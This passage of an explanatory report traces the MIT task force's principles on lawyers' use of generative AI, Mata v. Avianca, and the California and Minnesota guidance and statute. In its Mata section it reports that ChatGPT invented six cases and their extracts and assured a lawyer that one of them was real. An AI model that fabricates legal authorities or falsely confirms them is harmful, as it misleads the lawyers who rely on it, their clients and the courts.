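Version 0.2 has the same problem. Four of its seven principles are duties "to the client", and none mentions a court. Under Model Rule 3.3, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of law or fact to a court, must correct an earlier false statement if it was material, and must disclose directly adverse controlling cases that the other side has not cited. These duties apply even when they require the lawyer to reveal a client's confidential information, so they sometimes override confidentiality, which the task force listed first.

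In his blog post *MIT Task Force on Responsible Use of Generative AI for Law*, Ralph Losey, an American lawyer who writes about AI, suggested rewriting principle 5 because a lawyer in litigation has a duty to the court as well as to the client. He also complained that loyalty was a vague word and only part of a fiduciary's duty. That complaint is weak, since principle 2 covers care separately, but he is right about the duty to the court. A lawyer who read only principle 5 might conclude that it was up to the other side to find a false citation that helped the client.

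Principle 6 could fill part of the gap. It covers regulations "applicable to the usage of AI applications" where the lawyer practises, and courts began making such rules in the week that Version 0.2 came out. According to Loyola University Chicago, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required everyone appearing before him to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked the AI's language against print reporters or traditional databases. A lawyer who ignored that order would breach principle 6. But most judges had no such order, and Perlman thought the orders were a bad idea. Rule 3.3 applies to AI as it does to everything else a lawyer files, so principle 6 can be read to include it, but only a lawyer who already had the duty in mind would read it that way.

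Principle 7 helps more, because a lawyer who oversees all outputs will find a false citation before filing it. But it doesn't cover what the lawyer should do about a mistake discovered after filing.

### *Mata v. Avianca* as a test

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the case because he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, usually practised in state courts. The D.C. Bar explains that his usual database covered state cases fully but gave him only limited access to other cases. He used ChatGPT for the research, and on March 1, 2023, his firm filed a response that relied on six cases that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the response, without reading the cases. The D.C. Bar attributes the failure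 to Schwartz's misunderstanding of a technology that was new to him.

Avianca's lawyers told the court two weeks later that they couldn't find the cases. In April, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered LoDuca to produce them, and the plaintiff's lawyers submitted extracts that ChatGPT had also written. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. The Law Society of Ireland's *Let me put it to you* recounts that the judge asked Schwartz, "Can we agree that’s legal gibberish?" after reading a few lines aloud at the hearing in June.

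On June 22, Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to the judges named on the invented opinions. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He objected to the lawyers filing fake cases and standing by those cases after the court questioned them. He wrote that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had owned up when Avianca first raised the problem.

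The seven principles cover the filing itself well. Schwartz breached principle 4 by not understanding that ChatGPT could invent cases, principle 2 by not checking the cases elsewhere, and principle 7 by letting ChatGPT's output reach the court unreviewed. LoDuca never used ChatGPT, but he signed the filing that contained its output, and a duty of accountability should cover that too. Principle 6 adds little, because Starr's order came three months after the filing and applied only in his court.

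The principles deal poorly with what followed. D. Casey Flaherty of the legal technology company LexFusion told BusinessDay that the failure to make even a spot check was inexcusable but unsurprising, while the later fabrication was "willful misconduct". The lawyers' conduct in April served Mata badly, so one could call it a breach of care or loyalty. But they also misled the judge, and Version 0.2 has no principle about that. Following the list would probably have kept a lawyer from filing the cases, but it includes no instruction to tell the court once they have been filed.

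Lawyers still make the first mistake, long after *Mata* made it famous. The British solicitor whose use of ChatGPT the Upper Tribunal criticised in 2026 was before the tribunal because of a fake case citation, and he now faces an investigation. In Australia, *Treat your AI tool like a junior lawyer* (Doraisamy, 2026) reported on a session in which an adviser at Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, went through the costliest AI mistakes by the country's lawyers. The title's advice is close to principle 7 and assumes that the supervising lawyer reads the junior's work.

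## How the profession received the principles and how California used them

Version 0.2 was well received but got little scrutiny. Much of the early coverage drew on one article by the journalist Stephanie Wilkins, published at the start of August 2023. Baker Botts recommended her summary in a short post that called the project "worthy of the legal profession's attention" but did not discuss any principle in detail. On August 7, eDiscovery Today reprinted all seven principles and asked readers whether they would "gain traction". Its writer, Doug Austin, had discussed Wilkins's article with other commentators on an online panel the week before.

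Ralph Losey was more critical of the draft in *MIT Task Force on Responsible Use of Generative AI for Law*, which he posted on August 9. He asked for more practising lawyers on the task force, but it is hard to judge how fair that was without a full list of its members. His advice to work with bar associations was sound, because a state bar, unlike MIT, could put the principles in front of every lawyer it licensed.

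### How California came to use the draft

By the time Losey wrote, the State Bar of California's Standing Committee on Professional Responsibility and Conduct (COPRAC) had met twice about lawyers' use of generative AI. On May 18, 2023, two weeks before the date on Version 0.2, the chair of the bar's Board of Trustees had told the committee to explore how to regulate that use and to make recommendations by November.

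COPRAC surveyed lawyers about their use of AI, consulted experts and the founders of AI companies, and looked at what other jurisdictions were doing. It also read the task force's principles. Krueger and Doherty (2023) reported the results to the board on November 16 in *Recommendations from Committee on Professional Responsibility and Conduct*. They wrote that the committee's new Practical Guidance was based "in part" on the principles, the only outside publication on generative AI they name.

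This is good evidence of influence because it comes from the committee that wrote the guidance. It doesn't show which parts came from MIT, and the guidance never mentions the task force. Greenwood said on the EY podcast that he had advised California's working group. Krueger and Doherty mention unnamed experts who joined the group ad hoc, so their memo is consistent with his account but doesn't confirm it. If he did advise the group, some of the task force's influence may have come through conversation rather than the published text.

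### What California kept, moved and added

COPRAC started from the task force's premise that lawyers' existing duties cover generative AI. It arranged those duties differently, putting each piece of advice beside the rule or statute that supports it. The table compares Version 0.2 with the 2023 guidance and its May 2026 replacement.

| Subject | Version 0.2 | California, 2023 | California, 2026 |
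|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Principle 1 | Own heading | Own heading |
| Care | Principle 2 | Part of competence and diligence | Part of competence and diligence |
| Telling the client | Principle 3: notice, with consent where necessary | Lawyer "should consider" disclosure | Lawyer "must consider" disclosure |
| Competence | Principle 4 | Second heading, with diligence | First heading, with diligence |
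| Loyalty | Principle 5 | No heading | No heading |
| Obeying the law | Principle 6 | Own heading, and another for other jurisdictions | The same two headings |
| Supervision | Principle 7, covering AI | Covers lawyers and staff | Covers lawyers and staff; AI agents fall under competence |
| Candor to the tribunal | None | Own heading | Own heading, with a ban on filing by AI |
| Fees and costs | None | Own heading | Own heading, with more detail |
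| Discrimination | None | Own heading | Own heading |

Care and loyalty probably lost their headings because of the layout. They are general fiduciary duties and, unlike competence and confidentiality, neither has its own rule. The 2023 version kept some of their substance under competence, where it required lawyers to apply "diligence and prudence with respect to facts and law" and to make sure that AI output supported "the interests and priorities of the client". Neither phrase is in the 2026 version.

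The same layout helps to explain what California added, because a committee that goes through the rules one by one will reach rule 3.3, on candor to the tribunal, even if it wasn't thinking about courts. The 2023 guidance required lawyers to review everything AI produced before submitting it to a court and to "correct any errors or misleading statements made to the court". The instruction to correct errors fills the gap in Version 0.2 that *Mata v. Avianca* exposed. On discrimination, COPRAC warned that biased output could affect how a firm screens potential clients or employees.

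The entry on fees deals with a conflict of interest that the duty of loyalty covers only in general terms. If a memo that used to take ten hours now takes two with AI, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for only two. The 2026 version adds that a general AI subscription is overhead, which the lawyer must absorb. A lawyer may pass on the charge for a special tool used on one client's case if the fee agreement discloses it, but any markup needs the client's informed written consent.

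California's confidentiality guidance was at first stricter than the task force's and later moved closer to it. The task force had offered anonymising as one way to comply. California's 2023 guidance required that a lawyer "must anonymize client information", but it also listed what to check before entering confidential information, so it was unclear whether a lawyer using a secure tool still had to anonymise. In 2026 COPRAC dropped the sentence about anonymising and allowed lawyers to use a tool that poses a material risk if the client gives informed consent. The task force had listed informed consent as a safeguard in 2023.

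California was weaker than the task force on disclosure to clients. It listed factors for the lawyer to weigh, such as the novelty of the technology and the sophistication of the client, instead of adopting the task force's test of whether the client would be surprised and object. Changing "should consider" to "must consider" in 2026 made little practical difference, because a lawyer can meet the requirement by briefly considering disclosure and deciding against it.

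### The questions California postponed

The supervision section of the 2023 guidance covers only the supervision of people. Managers should set policies on AI and train their staff, and junior lawyers must not use AI unethically even if a senior lawyer tells them to. A lawyer who works alone would find nothing there about overseeing the software itself. The duty to check its output appears under competence.

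COPRAC knew that this left something out. Krueger and Doherty listed four questions for later study:

- how to balance rules and guidance so as to protect the public without losing the benefits of AI
- how to "supervise" nonhuman assistance that makes decisions autonomously
- whether the duty of competence should specifically require competence in generative AI
- whether lawyers should have to tell clients that they use it

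The last three match the principles that Saviano remembered the task force debating longest. The task force and COPRAC may have agreed on the easy duties because they were reading the same rules. They also had trouble with the same issues, which suggests that the rules didn't settle them, although Greenwood's advice could have drawn COPRAC's attention to those problems.

### The Supreme Court's letter and the 2026 guidance

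In a letter dated August 22, 2025, the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider adding the principles of the 2023 guidance to the comments to the rules, so that lawyers across the state would know about them. The court also asked the bar to consider lawyers' use of agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks with little or no human intervention. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) attach the letter to *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* and report that COPRAC responded by reconvening its working group, again with outside experts, and watching live demonstrations of AI agents. The trustees approved the new guidance in May 2026.

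COPRAC answers the question about supervising AI in a footnote to the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026): "the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents". Formal supervision under rules 5.1 to 5.3 still concerns people. California kept the word "supervise", which had made Greenwood uneasy, but based the duty on the competence rule instead. This has a practical advantage because the duty of competence also applies to lawyers who work alone.

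Under the guidance, the more a system does unprompted, the more controls the lawyer needs. An agent with standing access to a firm's email and files can expose one client's secrets while working for another, so the lawyer has to limit what it can access. Lawyers must not let AI file documents, communicate with a court or make representations on their behalf. They also must not let an agent send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. This would rule out the previous section's example of an agent that answers routine mail overnight, if its replies contain client information and nobody reads them first.

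COPRAC also wrote that lawyers are responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". Taken literally, this would remove much of the reason to use an agent, because an agent may make hundreds of small decisions in one task. A workable reading is that the lawyer must approve whatever affects the client or leaves the firm, but the guidance doesn't set that limit.

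### The proposed comments to the rules

In March 2026 COPRAC released draft comments to six rules. The first version drew attention for its breadth, as the title of LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) suggests. After a round of public comment that ended on May 4, COPRAC revised three of the six and opened a second round, which closed on August 6. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the revised proposals:

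- Rule 1.1 (competence): lawyers must exercise professional judgment over what they put into AI and what they get out of it, and must verify authorities they cite to clients or other parties.
- Rule 1.4 (communication): throughout a case, lawyers must assess whether they need to tell the client about their use of technology.
- Rule 1.6 (confidentiality): to "reveal" a client's information includes exposing it to a system where that creates a substantial risk of improper use.
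- Rule 3.3 (candor to the tribunal): lawyers must check that the authorities they cite to a court exist and that they have not misstated them or taken them out of context.
- Rule 5.1 (managers): firms' managers must make reasonable efforts to set policies on AI.
- Rule 5.3 (nonlawyer assistants): lawyers must instruct and supervise their assistants in the use of technology, including AI.

According to Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026), the revision raised the threshold for confidentiality violations and broadened the competence requirements. The new definition of "reveal" would help resolve the dispute over whether uploading a document discloses it. An upload would count as revealing the document when the risk is substantial, which a lawyer would judge by whether the provider keeps the data or trains on it, how secure the system is and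 who has access. The summary lists nothing specific to agents, although the court had asked the bar to consider them. The comment to rule 5.3 is again about human assistants.

The proposals would change only the comments to the rules. They still have to go to the trustees, and any change to the rules needs the Supreme Court's approval. On September 3 the California Courts' *Use AI?* (2026) still described new rules as "on the horizon", and neither the trustees nor the court is known to have adopted the proposals since.

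California has disciplined lawyers without waiting for them. Mohebbi and Brewer report that in April 2026 the State Bar publicised three discipline matters involving misuse of AI and invented authorities in court filings.

### The California statute

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The text of the law, Chapter 858 of that year's statutes, is in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). Lawyers may not "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. Those who use it must take reasonable steps to verify its output, correct errors in any material they use, and disclose the use of AI to the court for all documents they submit. Arbitrators may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI.

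The law doesn't specify how much help amounts to delegation. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists the measure among worker protections and says it stops lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs. Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026) concludes that lawyers can still use AI for research, drafting and document review as long as they make the legal judgments themselves. The two descriptions are compatible, but neither specifies how heavily a lawyer should edit an AI draft.

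A separate provision amends the state's law on sanctions. Every citation in a court filing must be "personally verified" by a lawyer responsible for the filing, even if a colleague or a traditional database supplied it. In *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, Carolino (2026) quotes Holland & Knight's view that verification may mean confirming that a case exists, is still good law and supports the point. The lawyer's firm is normally liable too. Under the existing procedure, lawyers generally have 21 days after a formal challenge to withdraw or correct a filing before the court can sanction them under this law, which gives them a reason to admit errors quickly.

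The sanctions law does not apply to discovery motions, which concern what evidence each side must hand over. The personal-verification rule therefore appears not to cover a false citation in one of those motions, though the citation would still breach the general duty to take reasonable steps to verify AI output.

The statute is also stricter about confidentiality than the 2026 guidance. A lawyer may put nonpublic information into an AI system only if access is restricted to the lawyer and people the lawyer has authorised and who must keep it confidential. The statute makes no exception for a client who consents to the risk. A business service whose staff can view prompts might still qualify if those staff have a duty of confidentiality and the lawyer authorises their access.

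Version 0.2 and SB 574 also differ on whom a lawyer should tell about using AI. The task force named only the client, while the statute names the court but not the client. The difference may matter less in litigation, where a client who reads the filings will see the disclosure, but a client who hires a lawyer to draft a will or negotiate a lease gets no such notice.

There is little sign that the law came from the task force. Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom's Desk* reports that the law codifies guidance from the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts. A California State Assembly analysis quotes existing guidance for judges that warns against entering "confidential, personal identifying" information, and the law uses the same words. The citation requirement draws on *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 decision in which a California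 appeal court imposed $10,000 in sanctions on a lawyer. Arnold & Porter finds that the confidentiality duty largely tracks the State Bar's 2023 guidance, so the task force may have had a slight, indirect effect there.

### Other bar associations

The Minnesota State Bar Association credited the task force more explicitly than California did. Its working group on AI and the unauthorised practice of law also considered lawyers' ethics. In its report, *Implications of Large Language Models (LLMs) on the Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2024), the group wrote that the task force had "impressed" it, reprinted all seven principles and saw "no need to re-create the wheel". It suggested that a future committee consider whether to adopt or adapt such work. The bar's assembly adopted the report in June 2024, but this did not make the principles part of Minnesota's rules.

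The Minnesota group agreed with the task force about supervision, writing that a lawyer must properly supervise work delegated "to both humans and to machines". It went further than the task force on fees, asking how long it would be before some authority ruled it unreasonable to spend ten hours on a task that an AI tool could do in two minutes.

The group also wrote that the task force's work had helped shape documents in California, Argentina and "several others". COPRAC's own memo confirms the California claim. The group names no document or author for Argentina, so that claim is unconfirmed.

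Similar lists of duties in other documents are weak evidence that the principles influenced them. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the association's House of Delegates approved on October 31, begins with competence and continues through scope of representation, diligence, communication, fees and confidentiality. That is the order of rules 1.1 to 1.6, so the drafters could have chosen these headings without seeing Version 0.2. The same caution applies to the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 and to the New York State Bar Association's *Report and Recommendations* (2024). The New Jersey State Bar Association's *NJSBA Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and the Law* includes a sample AI policy for firms and a list of questions to ask vendors, which are more practical than anything in the seven principles.

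State bars are starting to disagree about AI agents. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, December 2026) describes a proposed advisory opinion under which agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment, even with a lawyer supervising. California also bans some acts outright, such as filing by AI, but for most legal work it asks for meaningful supervision and review.
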